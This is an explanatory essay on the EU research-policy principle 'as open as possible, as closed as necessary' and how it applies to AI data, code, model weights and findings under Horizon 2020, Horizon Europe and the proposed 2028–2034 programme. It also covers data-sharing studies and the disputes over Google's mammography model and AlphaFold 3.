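# "As open as possible, as closed as necessary": how AI research justifies withholding data, code, models and findings

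## Where the principle comes from

"As open as possible, as closed as necessary" is a principle of European research policy. Under it, publicly funded research data is open by default, but researchers can restrict access where they have a good reason. The European Union (EU) adopted the phrase in 2016 and within a year applied it across its research funding programme. The principle matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI project produces data, code, models and findings, which its makers can publish or withhold separately.

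Suppose a university team with a European grant has trained an AI model on hospital records to warn doctors which patients are likely to develop sepsis. The team will probably write an article about its method and results, but it must also decide what to do with the code, the records, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Other researchers cannot check the results thoroughly without the records, but the records describe real patients. The hospital may hope to license the model to a company, although the public has already paid for all of this work.

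### Basic terms

The European Commission's *Guidelines to the Rules on Open Access to Scientific Publications* (2017) define open access as online access to scientific information that is free to the user and permits reuse. The Commission is the EU's executive body and runs its research programmes. Open data are data available on the same terms, so anyone may download, analyse, copy and pass them on. Metadata describe a dataset, including what it contains, who made it and how to request it. A data management plan sets out how a project will handle its data during and after the research, including which data it will share. Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in export law, both civil and military ones.

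FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Participants at a workshop in Leiden drafted these principles in 2014, and Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) formally published them in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. The aim was to help researchers, who were losing weeks to finding and combining poorly described datasets, and to make these tasks possible for software, which could hardly do them at all.

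Data can be FAIR without being open. *What is the difference between "FAIR data" and "Open data"*, published by GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes the principles, explains that the A means "accessible under well defined conditions". The sepsis team could keep its records on a locked server and still do well by FAIR standards if it published a catalogue entry stating what the records contain, who may apply to see them and on what terms. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that, for highly sensitive data, rich public metadata and clear access rules already achieve a high degree of "FAIRness". Data can also be open but barely FAIR, as with a spreadsheet on a public web page that has no explanation of its columns.

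The FAIR principles do not cover how to decide whether to withhold data. GO FAIR leaves that decision entirely to the data's owner and says the principles deliberately do not address the ethics of openness. A funder that wants to limit the owner's discretion needs a separate rule.

### The Horizon 2020 data pilot

The EU's rule grew out of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. Spichtinger and Siren recount in *The Development of Research Data Management Policies in Horizon 2020* that the Commission had no policy on research data in the preceding programme. In a 2011 Commission survey, 87% of respondents disagreed that Europe had no problem with access to research data, and 90% agreed that publicly funded data should in principle be free to reuse. The respondents were presumably people who cared about the subject, so the survey is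 weak evidence of what researchers at large thought. Legislators were more cautious. They wrote in the Horizon 2020 regulation that open access to data "should be promoted", taking into account privacy, national security and intellectual property.

"Promoted" is a weak verb, and the Commission responded with a pilot scheme. *Commission launches pilot to open up publicly funded research data* (2013) announced it on 16 December, and *Guidelines on Open Access to Scientific Publications and Research Data* (2013) sets out the terms. For 2014 and 2015 the pilot covered seven areas of the programme, worth about €3 billion or 20% of the budget. These included information and communication technologies but not health. A sepsis model could therefore fall inside or outside the pilot depending on which call had funded it, although projects outside could volunteer.

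Projects in the pilot could leave at any stage. The Commission let them leave if taking part conflicted with protecting commercially promising results, confidentiality for security reasons, the rules on personal data, or the project's main aim. A project could also leave because it would produce no data, or for any "other legitimate reason", which applicants typed into a free-text box. The commercial ground differs slightly from the rest because the same grant that called for openness also obliged its holders, under Horizon 2020 rules, to protect results they could reasonably expect to exploit.

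According to Spichtinger and Siren, 35% of projects in the pilot's core areas opted out from 2014 to 2016, most often over intellectual property, then over privacy, then because they expected no data. *EC announces open science cloud and open research data by default* reports early figures from the open-access network OpenAIRE, in which privacy accounted for 18% of opt-outs. Outside the core areas, 14% of projects opted in. The Commission did not count an opt-out against a proposal, so the rates reflect what applicants preferred when refusing carried no penalty. They do not measure how many refusals were necessary.

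### The ERAC opinion of February 2016

The pilot had a default and a list of exceptions before it had the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". *Moving Past a Binary Framework* (Biggs, 2026) traces the phrase to the Commission's 2016 guidance for the pilot. The European Research Area and Innovation Committee, an advisory body of national and Commission officials, used the phrase on 3 February of that year in its opinion on open research data (ERAC, 2016). The opinion put the phrase in quotation marks without naming a source, so the committee may well have borrowed it.

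ERAC used the phrase in the last of eleven optional recommendations, which dealt with legal issues. Its concerns there were mostly commercial. Companies often supply data to joint projects, and they might stay away if a project had to release everything at once, which would not benefit the public either. A researcher who wants a patent needs time to file for it before the data are released. ERAC therefore recommended "a balanced approach in either opening up or protecting data", and summarized this approach with the phrase. Its executive summary listed security issues alongside intellectual property under the same heading.

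Given how the phrase was later used, it is surprising that ERAC said its recommendations "do not apply to sensitive or confidential data", such as data that pose a security risk or fall under privacy or intellectual property law. It is hard to see how this exclusion fits with a recommendation about intellectual property. The opinion also did not cover hospital records, which are now a standard example of data that should be "as closed as necessary".

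### The Council conclusions of May 2016

The Netherlands, which had led the ERAC task force, held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2016 and made open science a priority. The Council, where ministers of the member states meet, adopted conclusions on the subject on 27 May. Such conclusions are political commitments and do not bind researchers. In a note on the *Draft Council conclusions on the transition towards an Open Science system* (2016), the presidency described them as setting "political goals".

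The phrase is in paragraph 14 of the Council of the European Union's *The transition towards an Open Science system* (2016). The Council begins by underlining that data from publicly funded projects "could be considered as a public good", a term it does not define. It then encourages member states, the Commission and others to take the "optimal reuse" of data as their point of departure, while recognising a need for "different access regimes". It gives the reasons for these:

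- intellectual property rights
- personal data protection and confidentiality
- security concerns
- global economic competitiveness
- "other legitimate interests"

"Therefore", the Council concludes, the underlying principle for the reuse of research data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary".

The paragraph is most naturally read as requiring anyone who wants to restrict access to explain why, since reuse is the point of departure. This is its main support for openness. The phrase "different access regimes" also matters because it includes partial restrictions, such as a hospital letting approved researchers work with records on a secure server. A privacy concern may justify that much restriction without justifying secrecy. But the list of reasons ends with an item broad enough to cover almost anything. The Council did not rank the reasons, explain how strong one must be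 before closure counts as necessary, or name anyone to decide.

The negotiators had changed this wording repeatedly during the spring. An earlier text had called research data "a Commons", meaning a resource that people hold jointly. In the version of 13 April, the Council of the European Union instead stated that the data "are" a public good. By 19 April the Council had softened "are" to "can be considered as", and by 4 May it had changed "can" to "could". In April the negotiators also moved the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" from the end of the paragraph on FAIR data and storage to directly after the list of reasons for restriction, to which they had just added economic competitiveness. After the move, the phrase reads as a settlement between reuse and a set of competing interests rather than as advice on good data management.

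In paragraph 15, which covers Horizon 2020 rather than research data in general, the Council of the European Union welcomes the Commission's plan to make the programme's data "open by default" and recognises a "right of opting out". The grounds for opting out are the same as those in paragraph 14, except for economic competitiveness, which the negotiators struck from paragraph 15 in April. Unlike a government designing a national policy, a Horizon 2020 project therefore could not cite competitiveness by name, though it could justify many of the same opt-outs by citing intellectual property or "other legitimate interests".

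Two more changes came in the draft of 4 May. Until then projects had a "possibility" of opting out on "well-justified" grounds. The Council of the European Union now called it a "right" and deleted "well-justified". The same revision brought in the words "open by default", where the text had spoken only of reuse as a basic principle. It looks like a trade, a firmer default for an easier exit, although the draft does not record who asked for either change. Whatever the motive, the adopted text asks less of a project that opts out than the slogan would suggest. (What grant holders must justify today depends on the present grant rules, which the next section covers.)

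### From pilot to default

The European Commission had announced its plan on 19 April 2016, in the middle of these negotiations. In its *European Cloud Initiative* (2016), the Commission promised to make all scientific data from Horizon 2020 open by default while keeping the existing opt-outs. It said that most projects in the pilot had accepted open data, but that the opt-outs were "also important". From the 2017 work programme onward, the pilot covered every thematic area, including health.

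The European Commission adopted the phrase to describe its own method. Its guidelines of March 2017 make open access the default for research data, acknowledge that "not all data can be open", and repeat the pilot's six grounds for opting out. They conclude that the approach "can therefore be described as" one that is as open as possible, as closed as necessary. A project could use the grounds to opt out entirely, in which case the Commission removed the open-data article, Article 29.3, from the grant agreement. It could also stay in and use the grounds to keep some or all of its datasets closed through its data management plan. For projects that stayed in, the article was a contractual duty, a stronger obligation than the Council conclusions imposed.

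The European Commission (2017) overstated the rule when it told the European Parliament that open access to data had been "mandatory for all projects funded by Horizon 2020" since January of that year. Some kinds of grant were exempt, and any project could opt out without penalty on any of the listed grounds. The Commission was more exact in its guidelines, where it explained that participation did not necessarily mean opening all data and that the focus was on good data management.

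Projects that opted out entirely did not have to write a data management plan. Spichtinger and Siren thought this was a mistake and argued that every project should write one, including those that keep all their data closed.

### A rule about data

The phrase entered European policy as a rule about research data, and it applies more clearly to some parts of an AI project than to others. It clearly covers the sepsis team's records, which are research data on any definition. The code is almost as clear a case, because the European Commission asked projects in the pilot to provide information about the software, algorithms and protocols that others would need to validate the results, and to provide the tools themselves where possible.

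The weights are harder to classify. The Commission defined research data as information, "in particular facts or numbers", that people collect to examine and reason from, and its examples included measurements, survey results and interview recordings. Weights are numbers, but researchers produce them through training rather than collect them. ERAC used a broader definition, which covers data that researchers create as well as collect, and all data essential for replicating a result. Weights arguably fit this definition, but ERAC was writing about datasets, and there is no sign that anyone in these discussions had trained models in mind.

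The pilot and the Council conclusions cite security as a reason to restrict access to data, but the Council of the European Union did not write the phrase to deal with dangerous findings. It made open access the default for publications and added that "no researcher should be prevented from publishing". The European Commission stressed that open access rules do not oblige grant holders to publish and apply only after they decide to do so. Neither text addresses whether a team that discovers something harmful should keep quiet.

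People have since applied the phrase more broadly. Biggs, a former American diplomat who works on research security, traces it from data management to the 2023 European code of conduct for research integrity, where it is a professional norm that still concerns data, and then to official statements about international collaboration in general. Canada and the G7 countries adopted variants that replace "closed" with "secure". Biggs objects to applying the phrase to collaboration. A decision about data is ultimately a yes or a no, because a given file is either released or withheld, and even tiered access consists of such decisions. A partnership between laboratories does not work this way, and making it more secure need not make it less open. Biggs would therefore keep the phrase for decisions about access to data. By the same reasoning, it should apply reasonably well to a file of model weights,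 which a team also either releases or withholds, but this is only an analogy and creates no duty under the 2016 and 2017 texts.

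## What the rule requires and which reasons it accepts

The EU wrote the phrase into law when it set up Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) provides for open access to research data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A grant holder's practical duties come from the grant agreement, its contract with the funder. Article 17 of the agreement covers dissemination and open science, and an annex gives the details. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) reproduces and explains the annex. The annex is contractually binding, while the explanations are only guidance, though many grant holders probably treat them as the rule. A company that trains models without such a grant has no duty under any of these texts.

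### Depositing, opening and justifying

Suppose the sepsis team has a Horizon Europe grant. It must write a data management plan, normally within six months of signing, and update it at the end of the project. If the project lasts more than a year, it must also update the plan halfway through. Under Horizon 2020, a project that opted out entirely needed no plan, but Horizon Europe has no such exemption. A Commission expert group recommended this kind of change in 2018. It advised funders to demand a justified statement whenever data cannot be open, "rather than allowing a wholesale opt-out" (quoted in Gobbato, 2020, *Open Science and the reuse of publicly funded research data*).

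The team then has to work out which of its data the rule covers. The rule applies to digital data the project generates, and the hospital's original records existed before the project began. But the European Commission also counts re-used data as generated if researchers have processed or modified them "in a systematic or methodical way". A training set the team has cleaned, linked and labelled would therefore fall under the rule even if the raw hospital files did not.

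The team must deposit these data in a trusted repository, an online archive that preserves files and gives them permanent identifiers. A laboratory website or a shared cloud folder does not count. The deadline is the end of the project, or the date of publication for data behind an article. The Commission accepts later deposit only in exceptional cases, such as when security rules apply. Deposited data need not be open, so the team can still restrict access to the sepsis records.

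The annex *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility (Article 17)* requires the team to open the deposited data under CC BY, CC0 or an equivalent licence, unless doing so would go against the team's legitimate interests or be contrary to "any other constraints". CC BY lets anyone reuse the data if they credit the source, and CC0 waives all rights. If the team keeps some or all of the data closed, it must justify this in its plan. The annex does not set a standard for how good the justification must be, and it does not explicitly require the team to consider whether a lesser restriction would have been enough.

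Even when the data are closed, the team has to describe the software and other tools that someone would need to reuse or validate them. It also has to publish metadata, including the authors, the date of deposit, the licence and any embargo. Under the annex, the metadata also need only be open as far as the team's legitimate interests and other constraints allow, though the Commission recommends opening them unless there are compelling reasons not to. A catalogue entry for hospital records is harmless, but if a dataset lists weaknesses in the control software of a power grid, an attacker might learn where to look from the title and the authors' names alone.

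### Publications, software and trained models

The rules for publications allow no exceptions. If the team publishes a peer-reviewed article, it must put a copy in a trusted repository and make it free to read and reuse from the day of publication. It can publish in a subscription journal only if it keeps enough rights to share its copy this way.

As under Horizon 2020, the team does not have to write an article, according to *Open science in Horizon Europe*, a guide for applicants from the European Research Executive Agency, which manages many of the programme's grants. It must still make its results public in some form as soon as feasible, perhaps on a website or at a conference, subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. The European Commission adds that a grant holder may not disseminate a result that needs protection as a trade secret, or whose disclosure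 would conflict with another obligation under the grant. The team can leave a sensitive detail out of an article, but it cannot restrict who reads the article once it is published, so it has to decide whether to withhold a finding before publishing.

Software and models fall under a third set of rules. The European Parliament and Council define "research output" to include software and algorithms, and the Commission's guidance adds "models". But the duty to provide open access covers only publications and data. For everything else the Commission "encourages" openness, unless a particular funding call requires it. The guidance does not specify whether "models" means trained AI models or scientific models in general, but a trained model fits easily among the other examples. Under Horizon Europe, then, model weights probably count not as research data but as another kind of output, which the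 team may keep to itself.

Somewhat oddly, the team must give a reason for withholding the records used to train its model, but not for withholding the model itself. The model could well be the more valuable part of the project and, in a different project, the more dangerous one.

If others would need the model to check the article's conclusions, the team must describe it in the repository and explain how to obtain it, including any dependence on commercial products. The Commission's guidance says this description may include "potential parameters". Machine-learning researchers use "parameters" as another word for weights, but the Commission seems to have meant settings, since it was asking for a description of the tool rather than the tool itself. REA tells grant holders that they "should" deposit the outputs needed for validation. This is best read as a recommendation, because the contract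 requires only information about those outputs. REA also tells applicants that they will score higher if they explain how they will follow the recommended practices, so a team that wants the grant has some incentive to promise its code or weights.

In a public emergency, the sepsis team may have to share its model even if commercial interest excuses it from open access. Some calls include an emergency clause, and if the funder invokes it, grant holders must immediately open any research output the clause covers. If open access would conflict with a team's legitimate interests, the team must instead license the output, on fair and reasonable terms, to organisations that need it to address the emergency and commit to putting it to wide use quickly.

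### The accepted reasons

REA lists the grounds on which applicants may keep data closed. The table pairs each ground with a hypothetical example from an AI project.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Commercial exploitation | A robotics team plans to license its labelled recordings of factory work |
| Data protection rules | A hospital's patient records were used to train the sepsis model |
| Privacy | Neighbours could recognise the speakers in a set of voice recordings, even without names |
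| Confidentiality | A railway supplied its maintenance logs under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Trade secrets | A chip maker's measurements would reveal how it runs its production line |
| EU competitive interests | Test data on a European battery design would help rivals elsewhere |
| Security rules | Training footage for an intruder alarm shows the blind spots of an airport's cameras |
| Intellectual property rights | A language dataset contains newspaper articles under copyright |
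| Other obligations under the grant | The data would disclose an invention before the team has applied for a patent |

Seeking a patent is a reason to delay releasing data. A single disclosure to someone outside the project, even in an email, may invalidate a later patent application, so REA tells grant holders to decide whether to file for a patent before publishing. Once the team has filed, it needs a different reason to keep the data closed.

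The European Commission writes that grant holders "may or must" keep data closed, depending on the reason. Data protection law can forbid the sepsis team from releasing records. When the reason is commercial exploitation, the team can choose whether to release them, and it stands to gain from that choice. The list does not separate mandatory reasons from optional ones, though a reader of a data management plan would presumably want to examine the optional ones more closely.

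The nine reasons do not include the risk that someone will misuse the data to hurt people. Security rules come closest, but where no such rule exists, a team worried about misuse has to rely on the general phrase "any other constraints".

### Open-ended and exclusive lists

The law behind REA's list is open-ended, although the list itself looks complete. Article 39 of the 2021 regulation introduces the constraints with "such as", and the grant agreement uses "in particular". A grant holder can therefore offer a reason that is not listed in any of these documents.

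UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science is stricter, though it is a political commitment by governments and does not bind researchers. It allows restrictions on access only if they are proportionate (roughly, no wider than their purpose needs) and justified on grounds it lists: human rights, national security, confidentiality, privacy and respect for the people studied, legal process and public order, intellectual property, personal information, sacred and secret indigenous knowledge, and rare or threatened species.

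UNESCO's list does not include commercial exploitation or economic competitiveness. Suppose the sepsis team plans no patent and has no contract requiring secrecy, but wants a two-year head start on a rival group building a similar product. Under the EU rule it can cite its legitimate interest in commercial exploitation, whereas under UNESCO's rule it would have to present the head start as a matter of intellectual property or confidentiality. It might succeed, because "confidentiality" can be read broadly.

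An open-ended list also allows better reasons for withholding data. If a team trains a model to count rhinos in camera-trap photographs, the locations in the data would help poachers. UNESCO's list explicitly covers this case. The EU's does not, but a team bound by the EU rule can still withhold the data under "any other constraints". It could use the same clause for data that could help someone build a weapon in a way that no security rule has foreseen. Under an exclusive list, the team could withhold such data only if one of the listed reasons was broad enough to cover it.

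The EU has a second rule on research data, in Article 10 of its 2019 Open Data Directive, which Gobbato quotes in full. The directive binds member states, which had until July 2021 to put it into national law. They must adopt policies, applying to funders and research organisations, that make publicly funded research data "open by default". In accordance with the principle, they must take into account intellectual property, personal data protection and confidentiality, security, and "legitimate commercial interests". The list does not begin with "such as" or end with "other legitimate interests", and it leaves out EU competitiveness. But the directive does not state that these are the only grounds, so it falls somewhere between the grant agreement and UNESCO's Recommendation.

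The directive, like ERAC's opinion, covers data that researchers produce as well as data they collect, so a model's weights could arguably qualify. Even if they did, the directive alone would not require anyone to publish them, because it works through national policies. Gobbato warned that its effect would depend on how governments drafted the exceptions for intellectual property and trade secrets.

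### How often projects kept data closed

The best figures on how grant holders use these reasons come from the Horizon 2020 pilot. In its first six months, according to OpenAIRE, about a third of 431 projects with signed agreements opted out. Intellectual property accounted for 37% of the opt-outs, about twice the share for privacy, and another 18% came from projects that expected to produce no data. Roughly one project in eight therefore opted out over intellectual property and one in sixteen over privacy. The projects without data had nothing to withhold, so the share that chose to withhold data was closer to 28%.

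EUDAT, a European network of data services, reported a lower preliminary rate, below 30%, but it counted proposals, and projects could still leave the pilot later. Some teams may have promised openness in their proposals and changed their minds once the partners or their lawyers looked at the details. The rates may also differ because they cover different projects.

A later evaluation for the Commission probably overstates how open the pilot projects' data were, because it counted only datasets that had been deposited or reported. *Monitoring the open access policy of Horizon 2020* (Notten, Grypari and colleagues, 2021) found 4,769 datasets from pilot projects with usable information on access. Of these, 95.2% were open, 2.9% restricted to certain users, 1.4% under embargo and 0.6% closed. Data that a team wants to keep closed are the least likely to appear in such a count. The health programme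 had 345 projects in the pilot, and the evaluators found 83 datasets with known access conditions, all of them open. It is very unlikely that 345 health projects produced no restricted data, so the restricted data are probably missing from the count.

Open data were not always easy to get, either. Notten and colleagues could reach the actual file for only 35% of the datasets that pilot projects had deposited in repositories, mainly because the metadata lacked a working link. So a dataset may be legally open but still unavailable to someone who wants to check a result.

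Horizon Europe has no opt-outs that could be counted. The nearest equivalent would be the justifications for withholding data in data management plans, but the European Commission only encourages grant holders to make these plans public. So an outsider may be unable to see either the data or the reason for withholding them.

### Whether commercial interest counts as necessity

The pilot figures fit the obvious objection that the rule's term "legitimate interests" is so broad that a grant holder can keep data closed for commercial convenience and call it necessary. The grant agreement does not define the term, and it sets a lower standard for a team's own interests than for those of its partners. A team can keep its data closed if it finds that opening them would be "against" its interests, whereas a partner that wants to stop the team from disseminating results must show that its legitimate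 interests would be "significantly harmed".

The Commission's guidance is somewhat stricter. It allows commercially valuable data to stay closed if openness "would undermine the exploitation" of results or make them harder to protect. On this reading, the sepsis team would have to explain what it plans to do with its data and how release would interfere with that plan, not just state that the data are worth money. However, the guidance does not require evidence that the plan is realistic.

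Research and technology organisations, the institutes that develop technology with industry, reply that protected results attract the investment needed to use them. The sepsis model needs clinical trials and regulatory approval before a hospital can rely on it, and a company may not pay for these if a competitor can use the same data to build the same product. The public could then have a free dataset but no working tool. The EU's 2021 regulation gives this argument some support. It requires grant holders to use their "best efforts" to exploit their results, so the funder can hardly treat commercial use as an illegitimate aim.

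Austin, Bei and colleagues led data management in ten Horizon 2020 projects on engineering materials, a field where a typical project costs €5 million to €10 million and involves ten or more partners. In *Lessons Learnt from Engineering Science Projects* (2021), they concluded that, for data of high intellectual and financial value, managed access would probably do more for discovery and innovation than open data. They describe their evidence as "primarily anecdotal", and ten projects from one field that depends heavily on industry cannot show much about research in general. Their conclusion also supports the industry reply only in part, because managed access still lets outsiders find the data, ask for them and use them on agreed terms. They favoured giving even restricted datasets a citable public record.

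The investment argument is convincing when the team plans to use the data and the plan depends on others not having them. It is much weaker for data that nobody intends to exploit. Under the 2021 regulation, a grant holder whose best efforts to exploit its results fail within a set period must advertise them on an online platform to find someone who will, unless the funder waives this requirement. The grant holder does not have to open the data at that point. This seems a missed opportunity, because the original commercial reason for keeping them closed has largely gone by then.

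### The programme for 2028 to 2034

The EU is negotiating the next version of Horizon Europe. The Commission published its proposal in July 2025, and member states agreed most of their position on 26 June 2026, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). The Council of the European Union's text, in *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), keeps the phrase "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" in Article 5(c) but would apply it to "research data and other results", whereas the 2021 regulation applies it to research data.

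The text from the Council of the European Union defines "results" very broadly, as any tangible or intangible outcome of a project, whatever its form, so code and trained models would count. If the wording survives and the grant agreement follows it, the sepsis team would need a reason to withhold its weights, as it now does for its data. That would remove the oddity in the present rules. But Article 5(c) is a general principle about encouraging open science, and the funder would have more grounds for setting the default of openness aside. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) allows the funder to adjust dissemination duties for strategic reasons, including economic security and technological sovereignty.

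Two new principles appear beside it. The first, Article 5(caa), is "dual-use by design". The programme would run some calls only for technologies with both civil and military uses, and could also support dual-use work in its open calls. This is a large change from Article 7 of the 2021 regulation, which requires research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The second, Article 5(cb), is research security, which includes preventing the "undesirable transfer of critical technology, results and knowledge". One of the Council's concerns is research that ends up serving a foreign military. The Council asks for proportionate, risk-based measures and describes them as necessary for collaborating safely and "as open as possible".

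These clauses do not contradict the principle of openness, but they would probably lead grant holders to invoke "as closed as necessary" more often. A programme that funds AI with military uses will produce more data and models that someone has a security reason to withhold. Civil projects could also be affected if reviewers come to expect a security assessment in every application.

Members of the European Parliament raised concerns about dual-use funding when the research commissioner presented the proposal in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*. The member states responded partly by seeking a cap on defence funding, according to the consultancy Martel Innovate's *EU Council agrees negotiating position on next research framwork programme FP10* (2026). The European University Association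 (EUA, 2026) welcomed several improvements in the June text but still had concerns about the "openness of the programme", which may refer more to who can take part than to what they must publish.

The June text is the Council's negotiating position and needs the Parliament's agreement to become law. A calendar Martel Innovate published in the summer had the Parliament voting in early October 2026 and three-way talks with the Commission starting later that month. In *Horizon Europe 2028-34 (FP10)*, ERA-LEARN expects adoption before the end of 2027. Article 5(c) could still change, and projects funded under the current programme remain bound by Article 17 of the grant agreements they signed.

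## What openness is for and what withholding costs

A Horizon Europe team that keeps data closed must give its reason, but the grant agreement does not require it to say who would lose out. That depends on what outsiders would have done with the data. Openness in AI research serves at least six purposes, and each requires the release of different parts of a project.

| Purpose | What outsiders would need from the sepsis team |
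|---|---|
| Checking a result | The model's predictions, what happened to the patients, and the code that computed the scores |
| Reproducing it | The training code, the settings and the records |
| Building on it | The code or weights, under a licence that allows changes |
| Outside safety research | A model they can test freely, and an account of how the team trained it |
| Fair access | Terms that do not depend on who is asking |
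| Limiting concentrated power | Enough to run or develop the system without the team's permission |

Checking a result takes much less work than reproducing it. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose that machine-learning conferences check results even when authors withhold their code. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's outputs and the script that turns those outputs into scores, and a reviewer would rerun the script. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one up to an hour. The sepsis team could pass such a check without releasing its weights or full records. A reviewer would catch a miscalculated score but not forged outputs, and could easily miss that the team had trained the model on the same patients it used for testing.

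An independent team reproduces a result by obtaining it again from the original code and data. If the code is missing, the team can try to rebuild it from the article. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff, a researcher who tried this for 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Withholding code therefore makes reproduction fail often, though not always, and leaves outsiders dependent on the original authors' goodwill.

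A hospital in another country may only want to know whether the sepsis model works on its own patients. To test this, it needs the weights and the code that runs them, but not the training records. Training code alone is not enough, because nobody can recreate the same model without the original data and settings (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*). The paper cites a study in which nearly half of the deep-learning models tested on outside data performed at least modestly worse there. The hospital can still run its test if the team withholds the records to protect patients, but not if the team withholds the weights to protect a product.

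A licence for academic use only lets university researchers check the model and build on it, but not a small company. Access through a website is narrower still. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that people who download a model gain a privacy and independence that a company's server does not guarantee. It also warns that openness spreads power less in AI than in ordinary software, because few organisations can afford to build a highly capable model even when they have the code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a dominant firm may open selected components to strengthen its position. It also describes "open-washing", in which a developer calls a system open while withholding what outsiders need to scrutinise it.

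### Data "available on request"

Many researchers write in their articles that the data are available on request, rather than publishing the data. This should let others check and reuse the data while the researchers screen whoever asks, but it seldom works.

In the best-known test, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak's *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022) examined 3,556 articles published in January 2019 by 333 BioMed Central journals. In 1,792 of them, the authors had indicated that they would share their data. Gabelica and colleagues wrote to these authors, but only 254 (14%) replied and 122 (6.8%) sent the data. According to the study, authors who make no statement about their data share them at about the same rate, so readers could infer almost nothing from a promise to share.

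*The reality of data sharing behaviour* (The Publication Plan, 2022) lists reasons authors gave for not sharing their data, including missing consent or ethical approval, a move to another project or institution, and misplaced files. Authors who never had participants' consent could not have kept their promise to share data even on the day of publication. A repository would prevent the loss of files, which is a good argument for the Horizon Europe rule that grant holders deposit even closed data.

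*Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment covering all fields of research, not only AI. The researchers sent 16,000 requests from fictional PhD students to authors who had offered data on request. Of the 13,503 requests that arrived, 1,813 (about 13%) received a real reply. That rate is close to the one in the 2022 study, but here 94.5% of the replies were positive. Ibrahim and colleagues counted a forwarded request as positive, which may explain part of the difference. Most of the failed requests went unanswered rather than being refused.

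The reply rate also depended on who asked. Authors answered 14.7% of requests from a white English student and 12.1% of those from a Black South African student. They also favoured requests from universities in England over those from universities in South Africa, and from higher-ranked universities over lower-ranked ones. A few authors wanted to be named as co-authors, and one asked for $1,000 in cryptocurrency. These differences matter for fair access, but they are small compared with the overall failure to reply, since even the white English student got no answer from more than 85% of authors.

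Personal contacts seem to help researchers get data on request. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* reports that 52% of requests for brain-imaging data for a series of meta-analyses received a reply and 29% produced useful material. Replies were less likely from authors the requesters did not know. A formal system of controlled access, with published criteria and someone responsible for answering, could avoid much of this. Offering data "on request" provides neither, and it should not count as a lesser form of openness unless the authors can show that they respond.

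### Google's breast-screening model

Two disputes over AI papers in *Nature* show what researchers lose when companies publish findings but withhold the means to test them. Both concerned a professional norm and the journal's policy, not a duty under an EU grant.

In January 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that their AI system for reading mammograms outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the code, the trained model or the data. They said that the training code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware to release, but that they had described their methods in enough detail for others to rebuild the system with public software.

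Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disputed this in October 2020 in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They listed settings missing from the article. For the part of the system that examined individual lesions, these included the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and the number of passes through the training data. They also argued that a prose description can hide a model's complexity, and that small details of the code may change the results. They wrote that without the code, the article amounted to the "promotion of a closed technology".

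They accepted that Google might be unable to publish patients' scans, but argued that privacy was no excuse for withholding code. Google could have released the code even if it would not run outside the company, with documentation and a small artificial dataset to show how it worked. It could also have published the model's predictions alongside the correct answers, so that others could redo the statistics. Where a dataset has to stay closed, they proposed that a few independent investigators should at least be able to examine it and verify the analysis.

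*Nature* printed Google's reply alongside the critique by Haibe-Kains and colleagues. McKinney and six co-authors supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They noted that any researcher could apply for access to the larger of their two datasets, which was British, and that the other was not theirs to share. They said that most of their code built on software Google had already made public, and that the rest, which moved data around and coordinated Google's computers, was of "scant scientific value". They gave several reasons for withholding the model. Regulators might class it as a medical device, and people could misuse it if Google released it without oversight. Questions of liability were unresolved. An attacker might extract information about patients from the weights. Companies also needed to be able to earn money from such systems.

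The critics were right about the article, since Google had to add settings it had thought readers did not need. Withholding the model is easier to justify than withholding the code, because a hospital might use an unapproved model on patients but could not treat anyone with code for moving files between computers. If that code has little scientific value, that explains why Google saw no point in releasing it, but it does not make secrecy necessary. Google also did not respond to the proposal to publish the model's predictions, which would have let outsiders check the main result without the code or the model.

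### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts the structures that proteins form with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2, which other scientists adapted for new purposes, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a web server for non-commercial use. Within an hour, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, structural biologists were emailing each other that they could not test the claims.

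Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, and nine other scientists wrote to the journal. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, began with what researchers had been able to do with AlphaFold 2 and its open code. They were "disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables" for the new model, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). An executable, a program people can run without seeing how it works, would have let them test the model on proteins they chose, but not study or modify it. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May.

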